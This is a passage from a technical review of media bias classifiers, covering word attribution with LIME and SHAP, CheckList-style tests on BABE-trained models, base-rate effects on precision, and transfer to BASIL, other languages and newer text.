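This assumes that all sentences are equally hard. If annotators instead always agreed on some sentences and split 70–30 on the rest, 71% of sentences would have to be difficult to produce the same overall disagreement. A panel of five would go against the wider majority on 16% of those difficult sentences, and the ceiling would fall to about 88%. If annotators split 50–50 on the difficult sentences, the ceiling would be 70%, but that is too pessimistic because classifiers already get about 85% right.

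The best BABE classifiers could therefore be close to the limit or ten points below it. Knowing the individual votes would narrow this range, but five per sentence are too few for a reliable estimate. If 10% of people would call a sentence biased, five annotators will be unanimous 59% of the time, which hides the disagreement and makes the limit look too high. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) studies this problem for emotion labels.

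*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that disagreement in subjective tasks often reflects different readings of a text rather than mistakes. The limit remains even so, because a classifier has no information about which readers will be on the panel. But it can learn how a particular panel tends to label, which could raise its score on BABE, where the same five people labelled all the original sentences.

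## Testing which words the classifier relies on

A classifier can match the labels by relying on spurious cues, which are words that predict the label without making a sentence biased. A politician's name becomes a spurious cue if most of the training sentences that mention it are biased. Test sentences from the same data set usually share this pattern, so relying on the name raises the test score too, and researchers cannot detect the problem from the score.

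Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Researchers look for such cues by estimating how much each word contributed to a prediction, or by changing sentences in a controlled way and checking whether the prediction changes when it should.

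### How word attribution works

The newsgroup example comes from the paper that introduced LIME, a method that explains one verdict at a time by removing words. For a bias classifier, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the sentence, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
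4. Fit a simple model that predicts the score by adding up one number for each word present.
5. Report the words with the largest numbers.

Step 4 fits the simple model by minimising Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where z is a copy, f(z) is the classifier's score, g(z) is the simple model's prediction and π(z) is the weight from step 3.

Suppose a classifier gives "Smith boasted about the bloated budget" a score of 0.90. The score is 0.85 without "boasted", 0.80 without "bloated" and 0.10 without either. If LIME weights the four versions equally, it assigns 0.375 to "boasted" and 0.425 to "bloated". SHAP, a related method that averages a word's effect over all combinations of the other words, gives the same result here.

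From these two numbers, a reader would wrongly expect removing "boasted" to lower the score by 0.375. Removing it lowers the score by only 0.05, because "bloated" alone is enough to trigger the verdict. A sum of separate contributions cannot represent the effect of words in combination. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges this limit.

LIME's results also depend on which copies it draws, because a sentence of 30 words has more than a billion possible copies and LIME uses only a sample of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

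### The words that BABE classifiers react to

In *Beyond the Surface*, Wessel and Horych (2024) applied LIME to a RoBERTa classifier trained on BABE. For each sentence labelled biased in BABE, they drew 100 copies and kept the five highest-scoring words. They then averaged the scores for each word, which gave a list of 4,237 words with scores from −0.377 to 0.776. The top-scoring words, such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", were emotive and occurred only once in the data.

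Wessel and Horych take this as a sign that the classifier relies too much on rare, strongly charged words. They rightly call the result only suggestive. An average over one occurrence varies much more than an average over fifty, so rare words would fill both ends of such a list even if the classifier treated rare and common words alike. With only 100 copies per sentence, each score is also noisy. And a detector of lexical bias should flag a loaded word like "heartlessness".

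Names are a clearer case of a spurious cue. Given only a name, the BABE model classified "Donald Trump" as biased with a confidence of 0.531 and "Hillary Clinton" as unbiased with a confidence of 0.809. However, the first score is barely above the threshold, and a name alone is an unusual input. Wessel and Horych measured the effect in whole sentences by training a classifier on part of BABE and testing it with and without the names of people, places and organisations. Macro F1 was 0.82 with the names and 0.79 without them, so names account for little of the score.

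*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) used SHAP to compare bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa, two other classifiers trained on BABE. The top words again included "heartlessness" for DA-RoBERTa, and included "boasted", "bloated" and "dubious" for bias-detector. Bias-detector relied mainly on evaluative words both when it flagged a sentence correctly and when it flagged one wrongly. For example, "illegal" raised the score in both cases. DA-RoBERTa's false alarms depended less on evaluative words and more on ordinary ones and the reporting verb "claims".

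The paper gives false positive rates of 15.6% for bias-detector and 5.7% for DA-RoBERTa, but these are the shares of false positives among the sentences Ghosh sampled for analysis (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). BABE's test set contains 441 neutral sentences, so the true rates are 8.4% and 2.7%. Twelve sentences are too few to show what causes DA-RoBERTa's false positives. Ghosh did not analyse the biased sentences the classifiers missed, so the study cannot explain the errors that matter most for a gate.

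When Ghosh and colleagues released bias-detector, they concluded that it avoids overreacting to political terms. They had compared its attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each word as it processes a sentence, with DA-RoBERTa's on two example sentences. DA-RoBERTa wrongly flagged one of them, a neutral sentence containing "Democratic socialism", and bias-detector did not. On the full test set, however, bias-detector wrongly flagged three times as many neutral sentences as DA-RoBERTa.

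### Whether the highlighted words are the real reason

An explanation is plausible if it highlights the words a person would choose, and faithful if it highlights the words the classifier used. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* tested plausibility and faithfulness separately on BERT and RoBERTa models, each in two sizes and with two kinds of training.

To test plausibility, the researchers compared three ways of ranking words by attention with the words that BABE's annotators had marked. They measured the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking. The 24 averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and 9 were below 0.5. The best of the three methods also took into account how much each attention weight affected the classification. The task is hard because annotators marked fewer than two tokens in a typical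 biased sentence of about 31 tokens. Even so, a heatmap of attention weights is poor evidence of what a bias classifier responds to.

The faithfulness test masked the marked words, which removed much of the evidence of bias. It then restored the original values in up to 30 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words. If a few heads carry the evidence, restoring them should bring back most of the difference between the scores of biased and unbiased sentences.

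In the ordinary RoBERTa-base model, this brought back almost none of the difference, although that model's highlighted words matched the annotators' best. Across the eight models, plausibility was not consistently related to how much of the difference the heads recovered. Eight models is a small sample, and low recovery may only mean that the evidence is spread over many heads. The researchers also did not test LIME or SHAP. Still, their results give no reason to trust an explanation just because it looks sensible.

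A user can check a single explanation by deleting the words it highlights and running the classifier again. If deleting them lowers the score no more than deleting the same number of other words does, the explanation is probably not faithful.

### Changing sentences instead of scoring words

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a method from software testing that needs no access to the inside of a model. Their method, CheckList, has three kinds of test:

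- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with an obvious answer. A plain factual statement, for example, should be classed as neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the verdict, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the verdict in a known way, such as adding "shockingly" to a neutral report.

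The last two do not need labelled sentences, because they compare the classifier's outputs before and after a change. Testers can also produce many sentences with little effort by filling a gap in a template with words from a list.

Wessel and Horych built an invariance test of this kind with 1,900 sentences. They wrote two biased and two neutral templates for each of seven categories, such as gender and religion, and filled the gaps with words for different groups. F1 was 0.98 for origin, 0.92 for politicians' names, 0.86 for both religion and political affiliation, 0.84 for disability, 0.70 for gender and 0.67 for occupation.

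Little can be concluded about the groups from these differences between categories, because each category has its own templates. One of the biased templates for origin links people from a given place to crime. One of those for occupation is much milder, praising workers who "truly are the pillars of our society's well-being". A single difficult template could explain the low score for occupation. A classifier that always missed one of the two biased templates and got the other three templates right would have an F1 of 0.67 for the biased class, the same as the reported score, or a macro F1 of 0.73.

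Differences within a category are better evidence, since only the group changes. F1 was 0.75 for sentences about women and 0.68 for those about men. It was higher for left-wing labels (0.91) than for right-wing ones (0.80). For politicians' names, however, it was higher for conservatives (0.97) than for socialists (0.89). The classifier is inconsistent, but these results do not show that it favours one political side.

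### Sentences that quote a biased statement

News reports often quote biased statements without endorsing them. To test how classifiers handle such quotes, Wessel and Horych took 50 biased and 50 neutral statements and put each inside a neutral frame, such as "Some say" followed by the statement in quotation marks.

| Sentence | Correct label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Biased statement alone | Biased | 82% |
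| Neutral statement alone | Neutral | 92% |
| Neutral sentence quoting a biased statement | Neutral | 48% |
| Neutral sentence quoting a neutral statement | Neutral | 98% |

The classifier flagged 41 of the 50 biased statements when they stood alone and 26 when they were in quotation marks. The quotation marks therefore had some effect, but not enough. The classifier left 48% of the quoted statements unflagged, and with 50 sentences that figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

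Some of the "correct" labels are also debatable. The sentence "Observers comment 'women are not suited for leadership roles'" names no source and presents a prejudice as an expert opinion, so an editor could reasonably call it biased. Wessel and Horych accept that sentences with quotations are sometimes biased. A fairer test would use quotations from named people in real news reports.

Other text classifiers make similar mistakes. In the original CheckList tests, a RoBERTa model was 94.8% accurate on held-out sentiment data but misclassified 30% of sentences in which the author disagrees with someone else, such as "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." Three commercial systems misclassified 45% to 68% of them.

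*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examines replies that repeat a harmful claim in order to reject it. GPT-4 mistook the repeated claim for the writer's own view in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. When asked to detect harmful content, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had misread this way and 5% of the others. Prompts that explained the difference between using a claim and mentioning it reduced the errors.

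A second model can remove some of these false alarms. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026), a study of political reporting on the news site Nation.Cymru, uses bias-detector to find loaded language near a party's name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checks whether the bias targets that party, because the harsh words may instead come from the party itself. This second step covers only flagged passages, so it cannot recover biased passages that bias-detector missed.

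### Adding loaded words to neutral sentences

Horych and colleagues used CheckList to compare their two RoBERTa classifiers, one trained on BABE's human labels and the other on Anno-lexical's labels from language models. The figures below are the share of test cases each classifier passed.

| Test | Expected result | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual sentences | Neutral | 95.1% | 96.4% |
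| Replace a location with another | No change | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Replace a name with a pronoun | No change | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Replace one minority with another | No change | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Add loaded adjectives and adverbs | Neutral becomes biased | 41.3% | 66.4% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who uses such a classifier to screen text. After the researchers added loaded words to neutral sentences, the classifier trained on human labels still passed 59% of them. Some insertions produced awkward sentences, such as one in which the EU "has shockingly secured up to outrageous 400 million doses" of a vaccine. The awkwardness may have made the test harder, but the other classifier caught many more of the same sentences.

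This result complicates the conclusion that BABE classifiers depend too much on loaded words. Wessel and Horych tested the same kind of model, but they took their list of words only from sentences that annotators had called biased. The list shows which words had the most influence in those sentences, not whether a loaded word is usually enough to get a sentence flagged. A classifier can give too much weight to "heartlessness" and still give none to "shockingly" in a sentence that otherwise reads like an agency report. Word attribution on flagged sentences would not reveal the second problem.

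The classifier trained on model labels did worse on all three invariance tests, but the gaps are small, between 1.3 and 4.3 percentage points, and each classifier comes from a single training run. The classifier trained on human labels may also be more stable partly because it reacts less to changes of any kind. A classifier that labelled everything neutral would pass the first four tests perfectly and fail only the last, so invariance tests are informative only alongside tests in which the label should change.

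### An attempted repair

*LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, 2025) describes BiasAdapt, a method meant to remove a classifier's dependence on group terms by changing the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo finds words in BABE that belong to one of six categories and suggests replacements from an opposing group, such as "she" for "he". BiasAdapt then makes up to three altered copies of each sentence and gives them the original label. Because the label stays the same whichever group a sentence mentions, the group should no longer help predict it.

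This added 10,986 sentences to the training data. Wessel then trained one RoBERTa model on the larger set and another on BABE alone, and ran both on the earlier invariance test. The table's averages and gaps come from the published scores for the three groups in each category, where the gap is the difference between the best and worst group.

| Category | Average F1, BABE | Average F1, BiasAdapt | Gap, BABE | Gap, BiasAdapt |
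|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Origin | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Religion | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Politicians' names | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Political affiliation | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Occupation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Wessel's main measure was the variance between groups, which fell in four categories. It appears unchanged in origin and religion only because of rounding, as the gaps in both widened slightly. Political affiliation is the one clear success, with a higher average and a smaller gap.

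A classifier can perform equally well across groups and still perform poorly. On gender, the classifier scored 0.54 for men, women and non-binary people alike, close to the 0.50 that guessing would achieve on this balanced test. A classifier that labelled every sentence neutral would also treat all groups identically, but it would miss all the bias. Anyone who tests a repair should therefore report the level of performance as well as the gap between groups. They should also give recall for each group, because F1 alone does not show whether the repaired classifier misses more biased sentences or flags more neutral ones.

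Wessel suggests that gender bias often depends on implicit associations, which the swaps may have disturbed. Swapping "she" for "he" in "She is caring and nurturing" removes the stereotype, but the altered copy keeps the old label. If that happened often, BiasAdapt trained the classifier on some wrong labels. But the gender test has only four templates, so a change in how the classifier labelled one of them could account for most of the fall.

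Chance may also explain some of the improvements. GPT-3.5 Turbo found 1,469 gender words in BABE but only 35 words for occupations. Swapping so few words seems unlikely to have made the results for occupations more even. Training both models several times from different random starting points would show how much the gaps vary by chance.

### Large language models also mark surface cues

Large language models, like small encoders, can also rely on easy cues. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on 50 English news articles. The task was to find passages likely to trigger one of nine cognitive biases in a reader, rather than to detect loaded words. One of the nine is authority bias, the tendency to accept a claim because of who makes it. Two trained annotators had marked the articles, and a third person settled the final labels.

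Given ten annotated articles as examples, the models named the triggers in an article nearly as well as people did. Their F1 was 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.75 when the researchers scored one annotator against the other. The models were much worse than people at locating the passages, with an F1 of 0.17 to 0.22 compared with 0.50.

The models overused the three triggers with the most obvious cues:

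| Trigger | Obvious cue | Articles, final human labels | Articles, average model | Unmarked passages with cue | Random text with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias | Negative word | 23 | 39 | 59% | 20% |
| Authority bias | Expert or institution | 19 | 30 | 59% | 26% |
| Declinism | Reference to the past | 6 | 10.5 | 35% | 11% |

The "unmarked passages" are those that a model selected for the trigger but no annotator had marked for any trigger. They made up 61% of the models' selections for these three triggers. Random stretches of text of the same length contained the cue less than half as often. In one article that contained no triggers, all six models labelled a death toll reported without comment as negativity bias, and a fact credited to a health agency as authority bias.

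The instructions may partly explain these errors. The models received a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators worked from a full codebook, which explains that a cited expert counts only when the credential replaces evidence. Fettach and De Bie suggest testing models with the whole codebook. The models also missed some triggers with less obvious cues. They found hindsight bias in 7.5 articles on average, compared with 11 in the human labels.

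### How large a test needs to be

Most of these tests are smaller than they look. Wessel and Horych's 1,900 invariance sentences come from 28 templates, about 68 from each. Adding more group words would give a more precise estimate of their effect, but would not show how the classifier handles other sentences. Wessel and Horych also test a single kind of model, as Wessel does, and the results for bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa show that two classifiers trained on the same data can make different errors.

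A builder can write a larger test without much expense. Measuring a miss rate of around 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 biased sentences, written separately rather than generated from a few templates. Each could have a neutral partner that differs only in the loaded word, and a version with a different name or group. The builder could count how often the classifier labels the biased sentence "neutral", how often it labels the neutral partner "biased", and how often changing only the name or group changes the label from "biased" to "neutral".

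## Applying the classifier to other kinds of text

Most published scores come from sentences that researchers held back from the data set they trained on. Users run the classifier on text from elsewhere, such as a new outlet, another country's news or social media, where it usually does worse. The fall can have three causes:

- Biased sentences are rarer in the new text, so false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags.
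- The wording or topics are unfamiliar, so the classifier misreads sentences.
- The people who labelled the new text meant something else by "biased", so their labels contradict what the classifier learned.

If bias is rarer in the new text than in the training data, a different threshold may be enough. If the wording is unfamiliar, the builder needs more varied training data. If the meaning of bias has changed, the builder needs labels that follow the new definition.

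A low score on new text can come from a change in what the labels mean, which is easy to mistake for a bad classifier. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, needed a test of whether a text is about politics, and labelled every article in several partisan collections "political". The best existing classifier then got only 33% right on one news collection. The researchers read the articles it had called non-political and found that most of them were non-political.

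Labels can also differ on the same text. When Fettach and De Bie labelled bias triggers in articles that already had labels for persuasion techniques, the two sets of labels overlapped only weakly.

### What the base rate does to precision

Precision depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the base rate π:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

The RoBERTa classifier that Horych and colleagues trained on BABE had a precision of 0.916 and a recall of 0.772 on the 1,000 test sentences, of which 559 were biased. It therefore caught about 432 biased sentences and wrongly flagged about 40 of the 441 neutral ones, a false positive rate of 0.09. If those two rates stayed the same on other text, its results would be as follows:

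| Share of sentences that are biased | Precision | Biased share of passed text |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (BABE test set) | 0.92 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.49 | 2.7% |
| 5.7% (BASIL, lexical bias) | 0.34 | 1.5% |
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.5% |

The classifier is equally good in every row and misses 23% of the biased sentences each time, but a reader who sees its highlights would trust it much less in the last row than in the first.

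A lower base rate also makes the classifier's scores too high. If the scores were accurate probabilities on the old text and only the base rate has changed, a user can correct them by multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

Correcting for a drop in the share of biased sentences from 56% to 5.7% multiplies the odds that a sentence is biased by about 0.047. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 0.43 to 1, or a probability of 0.30. The correction makes the scores better estimates of probability, but it keeps the sentences in the same order, so the classifier gets no better at telling biased sentences from unbiased ones. Flagging only sentences with a corrected score above 0.5 would raise precision but miss more bias.

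### From BABE to BASIL

The best-documented transfer is from BABE to BASIL, a set of 300 articles that Fan and colleagues annotated. BASIL covers 100 news events, ten from each year between 2010 and 2019, with one article per event from each of Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Two annotators worked separately on each event, reading its three articles side by side without knowing the outlets. They marked each passage that tended to change a reader's feelings about one of the story's main figures, and labelled it as lexical or informational bias. Fox's report that Paul Ryan "stood his ground against a barrage of Biden grins" is an example of inflammatory wording. The two annotators then agreed on the final labels together.

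The low scores mentioned earlier, a precision of 0.169 and a recall of 0.384, come from 7,919 BASIL sentences. Horych and colleagues do not say how many of these contain lexical bias, but van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, counted 448 in almost the same set. The table below uses that count, and its middle column assumes the same recall and false positive rate as on BABE.

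| | Expected if only the base rate changed | Implied by the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sentences caught, of 448 | 346 | 172 |
| Neutral sentences flagged, of 7,471 | 671 | 846 |
| Total flagged | 1,017 | 1,018 |
| Precision | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Recall | 0.77 | 0.38 |

The classifier flagged almost exactly as many sentences as expected, but only half the expected number of those were biased. The base rate explains why precision fell from 0.92 to 0.34. It cannot explain why recall halved, because recall is calculated only from the biased sentences. Recall fell by 39 percentage points, far more than the five or so that chance could account for when measuring it on 448 sentences.

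The published MCC of 0.174 is more consistent with about 520 biased sentences than with 448. With 520, the expected precision would be 0.38, and the conclusion would be the same.

### Why recall halved

Unfamiliar topics are probably not the main reason, because both data sets contain American political news from overlapping years. Quotations may have played a small part. Fan and colleagues' figures imply that about a quarter of BASIL's lexical bias is inside quotation marks. In the earlier test, a BABE-trained classifier flagged biased statements 30 points less often when they were in quotes. Even if BABE contained no quotations, this effect would lower recall on BASIL by only about seven points.

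Sampling may matter more. BASIL's biased sentences could be subtler than BABE's, which people had picked by hand.

A model trained on BASIL itself was no better at finding its lexical bias. Fan and colleagues' BERT had a recall of 0.39, almost the same as the classifier trained on BABE, though its precision was higher, at 0.29. BERT is a weaker encoder than RoBERTa, and fewer than 400 of its training sentences were biased, so a better model could probably catch more. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty comes from BASIL's labels rather than from switching data sets.

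People also found those labels hard to apply. Before discussion, the passages that two annotators marked for lexical bias overlapped with an F1 of only 0.14, compared with 0.34 for informational bias. The annotators' standard was also narrower than BABE's. Van den Berg and Markert found that 2,415 BASIL sentences contain at least one strongly subjective word from a standard list, and they suspect that this count reflects BASIL's subjective language more realistically than the 448 sentences the annotators marked. Some of the classifier's false alarms may therefore be correct by BABE's standard.

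Researchers could separate these explanations by relabelling a sample of BASIL sentences with BABE's instructions and no surrounding text. If the classifier matched the new labels well, the definition would be the main problem. If it still missed half the biased sentences, they would have to look at the wording.

Counting sentences with informational bias as biased does not solve the problem either. *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (Menzner and Leidner, 2024) counted both kinds of bias and tested several versions of GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4, after removing test sentences that closely resembled any in the training data.

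| Model | F1 on BABE | F1 on BASIL | Recall on BASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on BABE | 0.758 | 0.389 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on BASIL | 0.640 | 0.394 | 0.557 |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on BABE, BASIL and synthetic text | 0.750 | 0.412 | 0.609 |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 0.659 | 0.436 | 0.445 |

Fine-tuning on BASIL itself gave almost the same result on BASIL as fine-tuning on BABE. GPT-4 had the highest F1 on BASIL because it wrongly flagged fewer unbiased sentences, but it also missed more than half of the biased ones. All of these models are now old, and a current one might do better, but it would still be tested against labels that depend on the rest of the article.

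### Bias that a single sentence does not show

Informational bias, the more common kind in BASIL, appears in 1,221 sentences. Van den Berg and Markert give this example from an article about Mike Huckabee: "He was the longest-serving Arkansas governor, from 1996 to 2007." The sentence is factual, but the annotators marked it as bias in his favour because the article was announcing his run for president. In an article about older Republicans losing touch with a new generation, the same sentence could count against him.

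A classifier that reads one sentence at a time receives the same words in both cases, so it must give the same score. More training sentences cannot remove this limit. When the annotators could not agree whether a detail was relevant background or slant, they checked the other two articles on the event, which the classifier does not see. If another outlet had included the same detail, they usually treated it as relevant.

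Van den Berg and Markert built a model that also receives this information. It works in four steps:

1. A fine-tuned RoBERTa turns every sentence into a vector.
2. Three recurrent networks each read the sentence vectors of one article on the event and summarise it in a vector.
3. The model joins the three summaries to the vector of the sentence in question.
4. A final layer classifies the combined vector.

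They tested it on events that did not appear in the training data and averaged the results over five runs. The last row of the table comes from a later model that Guo and Zhu (2022) present in *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational Bias Detection*.

| What the model receives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone (RoBERTa) | 0.431 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Blocks of five neighbouring sentences | 0.423 | 0.369 | 0.387 |
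| The whole article | 0.388 | 0.478 | 0.428 |
| All three articles on the event | 0.397 | 0.496 | 0.441 |
| Neighbouring sentences, article and event combined | 0.478 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

The three articles helped most with informational bias outside quotation marks, where the sentence itself gave fewer clues. Recall rose from 0.28 to 0.39 there, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 inside quotation marks. Almost half of the informational bias in BASIL is in quotes, so a model can learn to treat quotation marks as a sign of it.

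Adding neighbouring sentences made the results worse, although in theory extra information should not hurt. *HierBias* includes a proof that context lowers the smallest achievable error whenever it contains information about the label that the sentence lacks. But the proof applies to the best possible classifier, and a real one has to learn from limited data. Van den Berg and Markert trained on about 6,400 separate sentences, but grouping them in blocks of five left only about 1,650 training examples, which they suspect was too few.

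Guo and Zhu's model uses context in two ways. During training, it moves a sentence's vector towards that of a sentence with the same label in another outlet's article on the same event, and away from that of a differently labelled sentence in its own article. This makes the model less likely to rely on an outlet's style. It then links related sentences in a network, such as those that mention the same person, and passes information along the links. Removing the links between sentences that share a name or other entity lowered F1 the most, but only from 0.461 to 0.456, so no single kind of link mattered much.

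These gains are small. When Guo and Zhu reran the earlier three-article model with half as many training passes, it scored only 0.429, compared with 0.421 for the sentence alone. Even the best models miss about half of the informational bias. The three-article model also needs other outlets' coverage of the same event, which may not exist for a new or automatically written article. It would still be the better choice for a gate, despite its lower F1, because its recall is higher than that of Guo and Zhu's model.

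### Much higher scores for the same data set

*HierBias* reports far higher F1 scores on BASIL than Horych and colleagues, whose RoBERTa scored 0.235. It also trained models on BABE and tested them on BASIL without further training. Plain RoBERTa scored 0.689, bias-detector 0.738 and the paper's own model 0.769.

Part of the gap arises because Horych and colleagues report F1 for the biased class, whereas *HierBias* reports macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the biased and neutral classes. BASIL consists mostly of neutral sentences, which are easy to classify correctly. The counts in the earlier table give Horych and colleagues' classifier an F1 of about 0.92 for the neutral class, so its macro F1 would be about 0.58.

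Averaging does not affect MCC, though, and the gap in MCC is just as wide. Horych and colleagues report 0.174 and *HierBias* reports 0.548 for the same kind of model. *HierBias* might have tested on equal numbers of biased and neutral sentences, but with the recall and false positive rate implied by Horych and colleagues' results, that would raise MCC only to about 0.31.

*HierBias* might also have counted sentences with informational bias as biased. Menzner and Leidner did so, and their published counts give an MCC of about 0.19 for GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on BABE and 0.29 for GPT-4. *HierBias* does not specify which labels or sentences it used, so the gap is unexplained.

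The macro F1 and MCC figures in *HierBias* also contradict each other. If macro F1 is F, MCC can be at most F/(2 − F). Let TP and TN be the numbers of correctly labelled biased and neutral sentences, and e the total number of errors. MCC cannot exceed the square root of [TP/(TP + e) × TN/(TN + e)]. Each fraction equals F1/(2 − F1) for its class, and for a given average F1 their product is largest when both classes have the same F1. A macro F1 of 0.738 therefore allows an MCC of at most 0.585, but *HierBias* gives 0.607 for bias-detector. Six of its seven BASIL results exceed the limit set by their macro F1.

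The figures would be possible if F1 covered only the biased class. In that case, averaging would not explain any of the difference from Horych and colleagues' 0.235. Their lower scores are safer to rely on, because they state which labels and sentences they used and because Menzner and Leidner, as well as Fan and colleagues, also found BASIL very hard.

### Other languages, platforms and years

For other languages, the closest evidence comes from CheckThat!, an annual competition that includes a task on sorting news sentences into subjective and objective, which overlaps with detecting lexical bias but is not identical to it. In 2025 the organisers provided training data in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, German and Italian, and also tested the systems on languages without training data, including Greek, Polish, Romanian and Ukrainian. Fasulo, Babboni and Tedeschini (2025), in *AI Wizards at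 CheckThat! 2025*, combined encoders with a separate sentiment score. Their system came first for Greek with a macro F1 of 0.51, but labelling each sentence by coin toss would score at most about 0.50.

That score may be low partly because the two classes were uneven in many of the languages, which lowers macro F1. Systems have done much better in languages they were trained on. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a subjectivity classifier trained and tested in three languages, with an F1 of 0.87 for Turkish, 0.78 for English and 0.74 for German. Those results come from the 2023 competition, so the comparison is only rough.

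Languages express subjectivity differently, which is probably one difficulty in applying a classifier to a new language. *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) lists differences in verb forms, word order, word choice and conventions of style. In German, for example, the verb form alone can show that a claim is someone else's, and a classifier trained only on English would not have learned this.

Volf and Simko studied a related task, in which a model labels a text's political leaning as left, centre or right. They combined 12 English-language data sets of news articles, tweets, short statements and podcast descriptions. Existing models, usually built for one kind of text, did poorly on the others. The tweets average 18 words, while articles in most of the news collections average over 500.

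Most of the news labels come from ratings of the outlet, while the tweets are labelled according to the author's party. A drop in performance from news to tweets therefore reflects both unfamiliar wording and a change in what "left" and "right" mean.

Ghosh and colleagues tested bias-detector only on BABE and left social media and other languages to future work, though they describe it as generalising well. BABE and BASIL are both American, so the transfer between them is also weak evidence of how a classifier would handle British or Indian news in English.

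Wikipedia is the other large source of training data, and the evidence on whether it helps with news is mixed. Krieger and colleagues found a small gain on BABE from training on Wikipedia edits first, but in the later MAGPIE experiments by Horych and colleagues, the resulting model did worse than plain RoBERTa. Ghosh and colleagues report that the Wikipedia-trained model missed a biased sentence praising a politician's "greatest achievements", and they suggest that its training data contained too few superlatives of the kind journalists use. This is only one example. All these models also had further training on news, so the experiments don't show how a classifier trained on Wikipedia alone would do.

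Researchers have paid even less attention to how classifiers perform on newer articles. The newest articles that Spinde and colleagues used for BABE date from mid-2020, before most of the people and events in today's news were prominent. The closest measurement comes from van den Berg and Markert, who compared two ways to split BASIL for detecting informational bias. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.499 when sentences from the same stories appeared in both training and test data, and 0.422 when none of the test stories appeared in the training data. Recall fell from 0.53 to 0.41.

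This measurement also best isolates the effect of unfamiliar topics, because the outlets, annotators, definition and base rate stayed the same. The loss could be larger for stories from later years. BASIL's ten events per year would allow a first check of this for lexical bias, but with about 45 biased sentences per year, recall would have to change by around 20 points to be distinguishable from chance.

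### What has helped on new text

Few researchers have tested a remedy on a data set not used in training. The clearest result for bias classifiers comes from Horych and colleagues, who also used BASIL to test the classifiers they had trained on Anno-lexical's model-generated labels. The last two columns below again assume that BASIL has 448 biased sentences.

| Training labels | Recall, BABE | Recall, BASIL | Precision, BASIL | BASIL sentences flagged | Biased share of passed text |
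|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 human | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 13% | 4.0% |
| 34,000 from language models | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 17% | 3.4% |
| 3,000 from language models | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 29% | 2.4% |

The classifier trained on 34,000 model labels caught about 53 more biased sentences than the one trained on human labels, and its precision was no lower. Its MCC was also slightly higher (0.205 compared with 0.174). Horych and colleagues support this with McNemar's test, but that test compares numbers of errors, and their precision and recall figures imply that the classifier trained on model labels made more errors, about 1,310 compared with 1,120. The test therefore confirms that the classifiers differ, but doesn't show that the one trained on model labels is better. The gain in recall is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test sentences, though each classifier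 was trained only once.

Of the three classifiers, the one trained on 3,000 model labels had the lowest MCC on BABE but lost the least recall on BASIL. It would make the best gate if the user can accept sending 29% of all sentences for rewriting, even though most of those sent are neutral. The classifier trained on human labels would make a poor gate for BASIL, because 4.0% of the sentences it passes are biased, compared with 5.7% when there is no gate.

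Combining many data sets also looks promising. Volf and Simko trained models on several of their political leaning data sets at once, tested them on data sets left out of training, and report better generalisation. They first compared every pair of data sets for identical texts and kept overlapping ones apart. Without that check, the test data may contain articles used in training.

Training on more text of the same kind helped less. Van den Berg and Markert tested a RoBERTa model that had been trained on additional news before fine-tuning. Its F1 for informational bias was 0.410, slightly below the ordinary version's 0.422. Additional training on BASIL's own text raised F1 to 0.431, but the gain was not statistically significant. RoBERTa's original training data already included much news text.

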